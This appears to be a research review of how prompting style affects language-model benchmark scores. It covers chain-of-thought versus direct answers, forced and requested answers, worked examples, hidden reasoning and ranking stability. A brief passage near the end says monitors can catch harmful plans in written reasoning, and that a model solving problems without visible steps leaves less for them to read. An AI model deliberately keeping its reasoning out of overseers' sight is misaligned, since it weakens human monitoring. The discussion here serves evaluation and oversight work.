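| Type of task | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
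| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The gain in mathematics depended on the model's generation. Llama 2 7B gained 8 points, from 9.3% to 17.2%, while the newer Llama 3.1 8B gained 32, from 16.0% to 47.8%. Writing out the steps presumably doesn't help much unless the model can do each one correctly.

Much of the gain from chain-of-thought on knowledge tests also came from mathematics. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Scores on history or law questions would probably differ little between direct answers and chain-of-thought, even though the overall MMLU score rises.

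Small average gains can hide large effects in opposite directions. On a task about assigning people to teams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 63.2% with direct answering to 80.4% with chain-of-thought, while the score of Phi-3 Small, a Microsoft model, fell from 61.6% to 47.2%. The gap between the two models grew from 1.6 to 33.2 percentage points.

Asking the model to reason affected scores much more than how the request was worded. Sprague and colleagues tried four common chain-of-thought templates with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, and the average scores hardly differed. Chain-of-thought also helped on nearly the same datasets when worked examples were added to both the direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts.

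### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

Thinking aloud makes people worse at some tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested whether it does the same to models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). In one experiment, they generated strings of letters from hidden rules, showed a model 15 of them, and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often recognize valid strings without being able to explain how. Guessing would score 50% on the test's 4,400 questions.

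GPT-4o's score fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when the model was asked to reason. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by 8 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 8.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not change significantly. The paper also reports a 36.3-point drop, but that figure compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, so it also reflects any other differences between the two models. GPT-4o's own 23-point drop is better evidence about prompting style.

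Chain-of-thought also lowered the face-recognition accuracy of all six vision models tested. But the 2025 version of the study reports mixed effects on three other tasks where deliberation hurts people's performance. The effect of deliberation on people is therefore only a rough guide to where chain-of-thought will hurt models.

More recent tests show similar problems with built-in reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with common-sense questions about what a speaker means, but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures on questions about other people's beliefs and intentions. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so the longer reasoning probably caused some of the failures, though difficult questions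 could also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures.

### Higher averages, less consistent answers

For two 2025 reports, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked models each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions many times. The repetition makes it possible to separate average accuracy from consistency.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompting Science Report 1* how much the pass criterion can matter, though they don't compare direct answering with chain-of-thought. They put each question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times under each of four prompts, then counted the questions that a model answered correctly every time, at least 90 times, and at least 51 times. One prompt specified the answer format and another omitted this instruction. The table shows how many percentage points the models' scores fell without it.

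| Correct answers required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 out of 100 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| 90 out of 100 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 51 out of 100 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Under the strictest criterion, the format instruction clearly helped both models. Under the majority criterion, it made no significant difference to either.

The report also concludes that neither model significantly beat random guessing under the strictest criterion, because it compares their scores with 25%. That baseline is too high. It should be close to 0%, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never answer the same four-option question correctly 100 times in a row.

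The other two prompts began with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's overall scores with the two were similar, but its success rate differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, even though they are the largest of 198.

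*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compares an instruction to answer directly with "Think step by step". It tests five models without built-in reasoning and three reasoning models, running each question 25 times with each prompt. Among the models without built-in reasoning, the average gain from chain-of-thought was largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant.

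The results change if a question counts as correct only when all 25 answers are right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points.

Chain-of-thought can raise a model's average score while making it less consistent, because it may help with hard questions but cause occasional mistakes on easy ones. Suppose a model answering directly gets an easy question right 25 times out of 25 and a hard one right 5 times. With chain-of-thought, it gets them right 24 and 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but the share of questions it always answers correctly falls from half to none. A user who can ask several times and take the majority answer would prefer chain-of-thought, whereas an automated system that can't tolerate any errors might do better with direct answers.

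The strict criterion is also harder to meet with more runs. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but only a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. The two reports' scores for perfect consistency are therefore not comparable.

Chain-of-thought prompting changed the reasoning models' average accuracy very little. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1 points under the strictest criterion. Replies took 20–80% longer, so the extra prompt is hard to justify for these models on this test.

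### When worked examples stop helping

Few-shot chain-of-thought became a standard way to test mathematical reasoning when models needed examples of how to reason. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still suits models that can reason without them. They ran three small open models from 2024 on GSM8K, using examples from either the dataset or the model's own correct solutions. For each kind of example, the table gives the best percentage score among prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

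| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | Model's own examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, scored almost 10 points lower with the dataset's examples than with the question alone. Examples that used Mathstral's own solutions caused no such drop, so the lower score probably came more from the style of the dataset's examples than from their presence. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating an unfamiliar style and format distracts the model from solving the problem. Llama, the least specialized of the three, scored much higher with dataset examples than with the question alone, but "Let's think step by step" helped it slightly more.

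The scoring rule can exaggerate how much worked examples lower scores. With one worked example from the dataset, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when the extractor looked for the dataset's answer marker, evidently because one example wasn't enough to teach the model to use it. The score was 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number.

Cheng and colleagues found similar results across a wider range of models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with up to 72 billion parameters. After they corrected the scoring, eight worked examples rarely improved the stronger models' results on GSM8K or on MATH, a set of competition problems. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples. Examples still significantly improved the results of older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B.

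Evidence is mixed on how worked examples affect dedicated reasoning models. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in scenarios with altered everyday rules, reports that DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included examples. Because the score without examples was already perfect, this test could not have shown a benefit. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, improved on mathematics as the number of chain-of-thought examples grew, while Llama 3.3, which has no built-in reasoning, got worse. Although some of these tests used 128 examples, far more than a typical benchmark prompt, the results rule out a general claim that examples hurt reasoning models.

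Results also conflict on classification, where the model chooses a label for a text. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores by 1–3% and often improved those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 10%, although Qwen3-8B got worse on one task. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), two examples lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.907 to 0.635, on a scale from 0 to 1, and with five or eight examples it recovered to only about 0.78. The study suggests that the examples prompted longer replies with irrelevant text around the label, so part of this drop may again reflect how the evaluators read the replies.

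Examples remain more useful for base models, which lack instruction training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions generally raised base models' scores on a set of 500 competition problems. For harder problems, it omits the examples because they can limit how long a model reasons. Without examples, however, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed much worse than other models.

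### A 48-point drop on GSM8K

The largest recent drop is in *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a training method for the Ouro models. Before producing each token, an Ouro model can pass its internal state through the same layers up to four times, so it can do some of its reasoning without writing it out. The team tested the models on GSM8K with three chain-of-thought examples, then again with no examples and no chain of thought. Scores are in percent.

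| Model | Three chain-of-thought examples | Zero-shot direct | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro 1.4B | 78.17 | 29.87 | 48.3 |
| Ouro 1.4B after LoopRPT training | 78.92 | 43.52 | 35.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 81.76 | 41.32 | 40.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B after LoopRPT training | 85.36 | 67.32 | 18.0 |

Prompting style also changes how much the training method appears to help. For the larger model, LoopRPT raises the score by 3.6 points under few-shot chain-of-thought, the usual test, and by 26 points under zero-shot direct answering.

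The experiment removes the examples and the reasoning together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The examples may have contributed little, because neither version of MMLU used chain-of-thought, and removing its five examples changed the two original models' scores by less than a point. But MMLU scoring compares option probabilities, whereas GSM8K scoring required an exact answer format that the examples would have demonstrated. Some of the drop on GSM8K could therefore come from correct answers in the wrong format, and some of LoopRPT's apparent benefit could likewise come from better formatting.

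### Which differences exceed sampling error

Whether a difference in score between prompting styles could be due to chance depends on the number of questions and on how many answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. If a fifth of the answers change this way, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, 1.2 on GSM8K and 0.4 on the full MMLU test. A difference needs to be about twice its standard error before an evaluator can be fairly confident that it isn't due to chance.

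The Ouro models' drops on GSM8K and Mathstral's loss of almost 10 points with dataset examples are far too large to be sampling error. The reasoning models' average changes of about 3 points on GPQA-Diamond are not clearly different from zero. However, GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions and could easily miss a real effect of that size, so these results are weak evidence that prompting style no longer affects scores.

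Outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, most individual gains from chain-of-thought are also hard to distinguish from chance. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 model-dataset pairs in knowledge, common sense and soft reasoning. Chain-of-thought significantly improved scores in 59 of them, but 26 of those were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro, where most of the gain came from mathematical questions. They set a strict significance threshold because they made many comparisons, so some of the other gains may be real but small.

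The choice between direct answering and chain-of-thought matters most when a question takes several dependent calculations and the model doesn't already work through them. A more capable model can still be sensitive to this choice. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought gained it 16.0 points over direct answering when they cut its direct answers short, but only 2.7 points when they just asked it to give the answer alone.

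## Whether a "direct answer" is the same condition for every model

A comparison of direct answering with chain-of-thought depends on the model giving a direct answer when asked for one. When researchers asked Qwen4-Max for only its final answer, it still wrote out its working on most mathematics questions. Its "direct" score therefore already included much of the benefit of reasoning, so the comparison understated that benefit.

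Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons had prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer. In the other 16, the evaluators did not limit how much the model wrote. They asked for the answer alone, showed examples that contained only answers, or posed the question with no instruction.

### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues therefore measured direct answering in two ways. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they sent the same request but also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply (called prefilling) and limited the model to 16 more tokens. They then subtracted each direct-answer score from the score with "Let's think step by step" to get two measures of the gain from chain-of-thought.

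One example is a question about dividing 10 by 2/3, to which the correct answer is 3/2. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's requested answer was correct, but it was 84 tokens long and included working. Its forced answer, "10 × 3/2", was wrong. With chain-of-thought, the model wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly. On this question, chain-of-thought therefore improves accuracy over the forced answer but not over the requested one.

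The main experiment covered 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The team repeated it on six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, and on the commercial flagship Qwen4-Max. They switched off built-in reasoning in models that had it. The tests were GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks), and 398 competition problems with numeric answers from MATH-500. The team held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to check the findings at the end. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Some of its answers are long names, so the limit for forced answers was 64 tokens. Every condition used 24 randomly drawn templates.

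### How often models reasoned anyway

The team counted a requested direct answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, and called the share of long answers w. Across the 29 models, w averaged 43% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100%, so the same request produced only short answers from some models and only long answers from others.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. A language model judge checked 2,525 requested answers and found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step, so w works as an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

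Long requested answers scored much closer to chain-of-thought answers than to forced answers. On MATH-500, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers on the same questions.

Asking more firmly for a direct answer helps only partly. With no instruction about working, nearly every GSM8K answer was long. When the team told models not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings the team tried, which makes it a much steadier baseline.

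This can matter a lot for a strong model such as Qwen4-Max. On the 398 MATH-500 problems, 79% of its requested answers were long, which accounts for most of the difference between the two gains given earlier, 2.7 points over requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 over forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). On smaller samples, the gains over requested and forced answers were 8.0 and 16.2 points for BIG-Bench Hard, and 1.4 and 6.1 for GSM8K.

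### Which models appear to gain most

Models differ so much in how often they reason in their requested direct answers that the order of their gains from chain-of-thought changes. If they all reasoned equally often, the gains would shrink by a similar proportion and their order would mostly stay the same. Ariel and colleagues compared which model in each pair gained more from chain-of-thought. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the result for about a fifth of pairs on each benchmark, from 18% on BIG-Bench Hard to 21% on MATH-500. These reversals concern which model gains more, not which scores higher.

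Changing only the template reversed about 4–8% of pairs on these benchmarks. Some of the reversals between baselines involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs with gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines also reversed. Reversals also occurred among the six larger models, in 9 of 45 comparisons.

The choice of baseline also affects the evidence for the common claim that chain-of-thought helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues checked this claim in eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain from chain-of-thought rose with size in seven series when measured against requested answers, but in only four when measured against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones.

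The choice of baseline also explains why the effect of examples changed sign on GSM8K. Five examples with answers alone lowered average requested accuracy by 5.67 points, because models mostly stopped writing out their working, but raised forced accuracy by 2.87 points. Forced answers already left no room for working, so the examples could affect accuracy only in other ways. Depending on the baseline, an evaluator could honestly report that five-shot prompting harms arithmetic or that it helps.

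On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of examples raised accuracy by 21.72 points when only correct answers in the required box counted, but by 1.42 points when correct answers outside the box also counted. Most of the larger gain came from teaching models to put the answer in the box.

### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

An evaluator who has only forced answers can estimate what the gain over requested answers would be. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. If long requested answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, then

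R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

and therefore

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w is 0.79 and C − F is 16.0 points, so the corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over requested answers was 2.7 points. The table also applies the formula to three of the larger models, with gains in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Corrected gain | Measured gain over requested answers |
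| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, MATH-500 | 38.5% | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 41.4% | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, GSM8K | 0.3% | 45.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 |

The correction is close for DeepSeek and fairly close for Llama, but 11 points off for Qwen3.5 122B. Qwen nearly always gave a short answer when asked, but its requested answers were right only 40.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for its forced answers. Beginning the reply for the model must have changed something besides the amount of written reasoning, so forced answering doesn't purely measure performance without reasoning, and a correction based on length can't fix this.

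Across the 29 models, the correction worked best on MATH-500. Forced gains ranked 84 of the 406 pairs of models differently from requested gains, while corrected gains ranked only 24 differently. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the team accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, where corrected gains misordered 88 pairs of models and uncorrected gains misordered 84. Length is a poor sign of reasoning on that benchmark. Only 20% of answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, because many were long names. A cutoff of 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that contained one. Chain-of-thought also had little effect on HotpotQA, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to reorder models.

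The correction is still useful in mathematics because w is easy to measure. Measuring it requires no answer key, and estimates from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with those from the full run. Suppose a team can run chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and will ask the rest for direct answers. Choosing the third with the largest forced gains on MATH-500 would lose 13.2 points per chosen model compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by corrected gains would reduce that loss to 0.8 points.

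### Other comparisons of direct-answer conditions

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied how models extract an answer from a chain of reasoning, and included a control condition with no reasoning supplied. The questions were the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with ten attempts at each. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 28.33% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 46.33% when they could write freely, but both scored 0% when the researchers began the reply with "Thus, the answer is".

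When a full chain of reasoning was supplied, the opening phrase made little or no difference. OLMo scored 78.00% with or without it, and DeepSeek's two scores were less than a point apart. Without supplied reasoning, the phrase seems to have kept the models from doing their own. But the same change of method lowered three models' scores by 46, 28 and 3 points, and the smallest drop was GPT-OSS-120B's, from 7% to 4%. On the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek lost 20 points and OLMo's score didn't fall.

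The form of the question also affects whether a model answers directly. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, using a judge model to check the text around each answer for an explicit reasoning step. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Across the models, visible reasoning was much less common on multiple-choice questions and rare on yes-or-no questions.

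Benchmarks differ in how often they elicit visible reasoning partly because of question format, not only because of subject. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on rewritten multiple-choice mathematics questions. When they proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, the model reasoned visibly in 36.9% of replies. When they removed the options and asked for the value, it did so in 90.1%. On ordinary MMLU questions, which all have four options, the same model reasoned visibly in 4.1% of replies on the humanities and 59.7% on science and mathematics. A single MMLU score for "direct answering" can therefore mix questions that the model answered directly with questions that it worked through.

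Lei and colleagues also measured how much accuracy fell when they tried to prevent models from reasoning. Asking for the answer "without any reasoning" reduced the share of replies to open-ended questions that contained visible reasoning from 99.7% to 62.0%, and lowered average accuracy by about 15 points. Beginning the reply inside an answer box lowered the average accuracy of four models from 83.78% to 32.76%. Some of these models then reasoned inside the box or corrected themselves after it, but the scoring rule counted only the first box. The lower score therefore reflects the accuracy of the models' first answers and isn't evidence that they had stopped reasoning.

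Evidence from *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) is more reassuring at first sight. Guan, Li and colleagues compared two no-reasoning conditions for six reasoning models on mathematics, science and programming. In one, they closed the model's thinking section before it had written anything, and in the other, they asked for an answer without a reasoning trace. The averages were 36.25% and 37.43%, although individual results differed by up to 6 points.

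However, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens after the closed thinking section, enough for a complete solution. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 82% on MATH-500 in this condition, while the median forced score in Ariel and colleagues' panel was 22% on the numeric questions. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that the DeepSeek model reasoned in its answer. The close averages are therefore weak evidence that requested and forced answers are interchangeable.

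### When reasoning can't be switched off

Evaluators can't turn off built-in reasoning in many current flagship models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to disable it. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts the request except at the two highest effort settings. OpenAI doesn't allow reasoning to be disabled for GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, though it did for the earlier GPT-5.6. Google doesn't allow this for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

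Evaluators may also be unable to force a direct answer by writing the start of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models return an error if a developer tries this. In Anthropic's tests, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, which includes its default, high.

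A tight token limit doesn't solve the problem either, because hidden reasoning counts toward the limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, for example, the model can run out before it writes any visible text. An evaluator who marks the empty reply wrong then records a failure that doesn't show whether the model could answer directly. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using its reasoning models.

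For models with hidden reasoning, the "direct" and "chain-of-thought" prompts may differ only in how much working appears in the visible reply. A small gap between the two scores then means that extra visible working adds little to the hidden reasoning. It doesn't show how the model would do without reasoning, and it can't fairly be compared with the drop in score of an open model that had to answer within 16 tokens. The same caution applies to the changes of about 3 points that Meincke and colleagues measured in reasoning models.

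Evaluators can at least check whether hidden reasoning took place. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens for each reply, and Anthropic returns a marked block when the model has thought, though never the raw text. A direct score computed only from questions on which the model skipped thinking would cover an unusually easy part of the test, because models tend to think less about simple questions. Running the model at its lowest effort setting on every question is better, as long as the evaluator labels the result as low-effort reasoning.

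The chain-of-thought prompt also needs checking, because Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the visible reply. Evaluators should count such refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Why accuracy without written reasoning matters

Some users need answers without written reasoning because they can't wait or pay for it. OpenAI lists voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification as common uses for models with reasoning switched off. Developers of these applications need to know how accurate the model is under the request they will send, so the appropriate measure is accuracy when a direct answer is requested, even if some answers turn out long.

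Whether a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps also matters to people who monitor AI systems. They have a chance of noticing a harmful plan if the model has to write out its steps, and less to read if it doesn't.

Forced accuracy is the more relevant measure here, because a model that is only requested to answer directly can still write out steps that a monitor could read. Qwen4-Max's forced answers were right on 83.9% of a sample of 100 MATH-500 questions. It may have remembered some of the answers, since the problems have been public for years, but most of the smaller models scored far lower. For this purpose, a rise in forced accuracy matters even if the model's chain-of-thought score stays the same.

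### What to report about the direct answer

Ariel and colleagues recommend stating how the evaluator obtained the direct answer and giving each model's w. In practice, a reader needs:

- the exact request for the answer, including anything it says about working
- whether the evaluator began the reply, with what text, and where it had to stop
- whether built-in reasoning was off, or which effort setting the model used
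- the share of long answers for each model, the cutoff that defines "long", and whether the count includes hidden tokens
- which answer counted if the reply contained several, and how many replies had no readable answer.

The evaluator should report the share of long answers separately for each benchmark, and for each broad subject if the benchmark covers several, because a single average would hide differences like the one between humanities and science on MMLU. Where answers are long names or sentences, length alone won't identify reasoning, so the evaluator should also have a person or a judge model read a sample.

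If the evaluator doesn't know how people will use the models, it makes sense to measure both requested and forced direct answers. This doesn't have to take more questions. Ariel and colleagues simulated trials of 100 questions, with half the direct answers requested and half forced, and used them to choose which models should get chain-of-thought. They judged each trial by its loss under whichever of the two baselines made that loss larger. On GSM8K, the split trial lost 1.83 points per chosen model, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two trials that used only one kind of answer. The split trial also did better on the other three benchmarks.

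## Whether model rankings survive, and how much of the change comes from scoring

If changing the prompting style moved every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would be reproducible even though the scores weren't. In the three-model example, B gains more than A from chain-of-thought, so they swap places. Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real models and how much of it comes from the way evaluators read the answers.

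### Two measures of a changed ranking

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same K models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (K × (K² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if three models rank A, B, C under zero-shot direct answering and B, A, C under chain-of-thought, A and B each move by one place. The squared rank differences then sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. With more than two prompting styles, evaluators usually average the correlation over all pairs of styles.

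The rank-flip rate, which Li and colleagues introduced in *SafetyRepro*, looks at two models at a time. Suppose an evaluator tests both models in a set C of set-ups. The first model scores higher in N+ of them and the second in N−. Then

rank-flip rate = min(N+, N−) / |C|,

where |C| is the number of set-ups. A beats B under two of the three styles and loses under one, so their rate is 1/3. A always beats C, so that rate is zero. The rate can't exceed 50%, because it counts only the set-ups won by the model that usually loses.

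Both measures count a lead of one question the same as a lead of 20 points. Rank correlation also depends on which other models are in the table. Adding a fourth model that always comes last would raise the correlation in the example from 0.5 to 0.8, even though A and B would still swap places.

### Three small models in 612 tests

Li and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, all instruction-trained and compressed to 4-bit precision. Besides TruthfulQA, BBQ and ToxiGen, they used CrowS-Pairs, another test of social bias, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Each benchmark supplied 292 or 295 questions, the same ones in every set-up. The team varied four things:

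- the template: a minimal one, one that gives the model a role, one with detailed multiple-choice instructions, and one that asks for chain-of-thought
- the randomness: none, temperature 0.3 or temperature 0.7
- the number of worked examples: none, three or five
- the scoring rule: extracting an answer from generated text, or comparing option probabilities.

Temperature does not affect option probabilities, so there are 36 set-ups with generated answers and 12 with option probabilities. CrowS-Pairs allows only option probabilities, so it has 12 set-ups, while the other four benchmarks have all 48. Across three models, this makes 612 combinations.

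The table gives the highest rank-flip rate for any pair of models, in percent.

| Benchmark | All set-ups | Without the chain-of-thought template | Generated answers only | Option probabilities only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 41.7 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| BBQ | 43.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
| XSTest | 29.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 16.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0 | 0.0 | n/a | 25.0 |

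On TruthfulQA, the model that was usually behind in one pair was ahead in 23 of 48 set-ups. All six possible rankings of the three models occurred on XSTest, so an evaluator could have produced any of them. Five rankings each occurred on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, four on BBQ and three on CrowS-Pairs.

Most of these flips don't require a switch between direct answering and chain-of-thought. Without the chain-of-thought template, all six orders still occurred on XSTest, though one depended on the temperature of 0.7. The highest reversal rates on ToxiGen and XSTest went up, because almost none of the removed set-ups had gone against the majority. CrowS-Pairs is the exception, since the three set-ups with the chain-of-thought template account for every reversal in the pair of models with the highest rate. But the models generated no text on that benchmark, so the request to think step by step can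 only have acted as extra words before the options.

The scoring rule matters most on TruthfulQA and BBQ. With the minimal template and no examples, Yi came first and Qwen last on TruthfulQA when the models generated their answers. When the team compared option probabilities instead, Mistral came first and Yi last. All 12 set-ups with option probabilities gave the same order, so the choice of scoring rule alone could decide the ranking. Changing only the scoring rule moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by as much as 46.8 points.

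On ToxiGen and XSTest, the highest rate was at least as large with generated answers alone as with both scoring rules. Unreadable answers don't explain this, although the chain-of-thought template lowered the average share of readable answers to 88% on ToxiGen and 91% on XSTest. When the team kept only set-ups in which at least 95% of every model's answers were readable, the highest rates were 36.1% on ToxiGen and 28.2% on XSTest, and all six model orders still occurred on XSTest.

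The percentages describe only this grid of settings, not the chance that a published ranking is wrong. Li and colleagues chose the settings by hand from common practice, and a grid with more templates or fewer temperatures would give different rates. They also used only one draw of worked examples. Some flips probably involve tiny leads. If only one of two models is right on a fifth of 295 questions, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The order on TruthfulQA did hold on three random subsets of the questions, but the team checked only four set-ups, and each subset contained 80% of the original questions.

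An earlier version of the team's own code cut off the end of long prompts, which sometimes removed the test question and left only the worked examples. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed individual scores by up to 51 points.

Larger models varied less on some benchmarks. Li and colleagues repeated four set-ups, two templates with each scoring rule, on Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B. On XSTest, the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank from 34.6 to 6.8 points for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. ToxiGen showed a similar pattern. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 to 63.1 points for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi, and on BBQ it stayed above 40 points for both. Mixing scoring rules had added most to the flip rate on TruthfulQA and BBQ, so using a larger model may not remove variation caused by scoring.

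### Pass or fail at a threshold

Someone deciding whether to approve a model may compare its score with a minimum instead of with another model. Li and colleagues calculated how often two set-ups chosen at random would disagree about whether a model passes. If a share p of n set-ups give a pass, the rate of disagreement is

2n / (n − 1) × p × (1 − p).

Mistral scored at least 50% on TruthfulQA in 24 of 48 set-ups, so two different set-ups picked at random would disagree 51.1% of the time about whether it reached that score. For Qwen on BBQ, with a minimum score of 70%, they would disagree 49.6% of the time.

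But other verdicts never changed. All three models scored above 50% on ToxiGen and XSTest in every set-up, and neither Mistral nor Qwen ever reached 70% on TruthfulQA, although Qwen's scores ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%. A wide range of scores changes the verdict only when the threshold lies inside it, so an evaluator who knows the threshold can ignore much of the variation.

### Seven open reasoning models

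Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared model rankings under prompts they called zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought. They tested three Gemma 4 models, two Qwen3 models and two Phi-4 reasoning models on GSM8K, the easier problems in MATH, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Mathematics has 70% of the weight in their overall score.

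The overall rankings were very similar. The rank correlation was 0.96 between zero-shot and chain-of-thought and 0.93 between zero-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought. With seven models, 0.93 means that two neighboring pairs changed places. One of those pairs was at the top, where Gemma-4-26B-A4B led the smaller Gemma-4-E4B by 2.5 points with the zero-shot prompt and trailed it by 5.9 with few-shot chain-of-thought.

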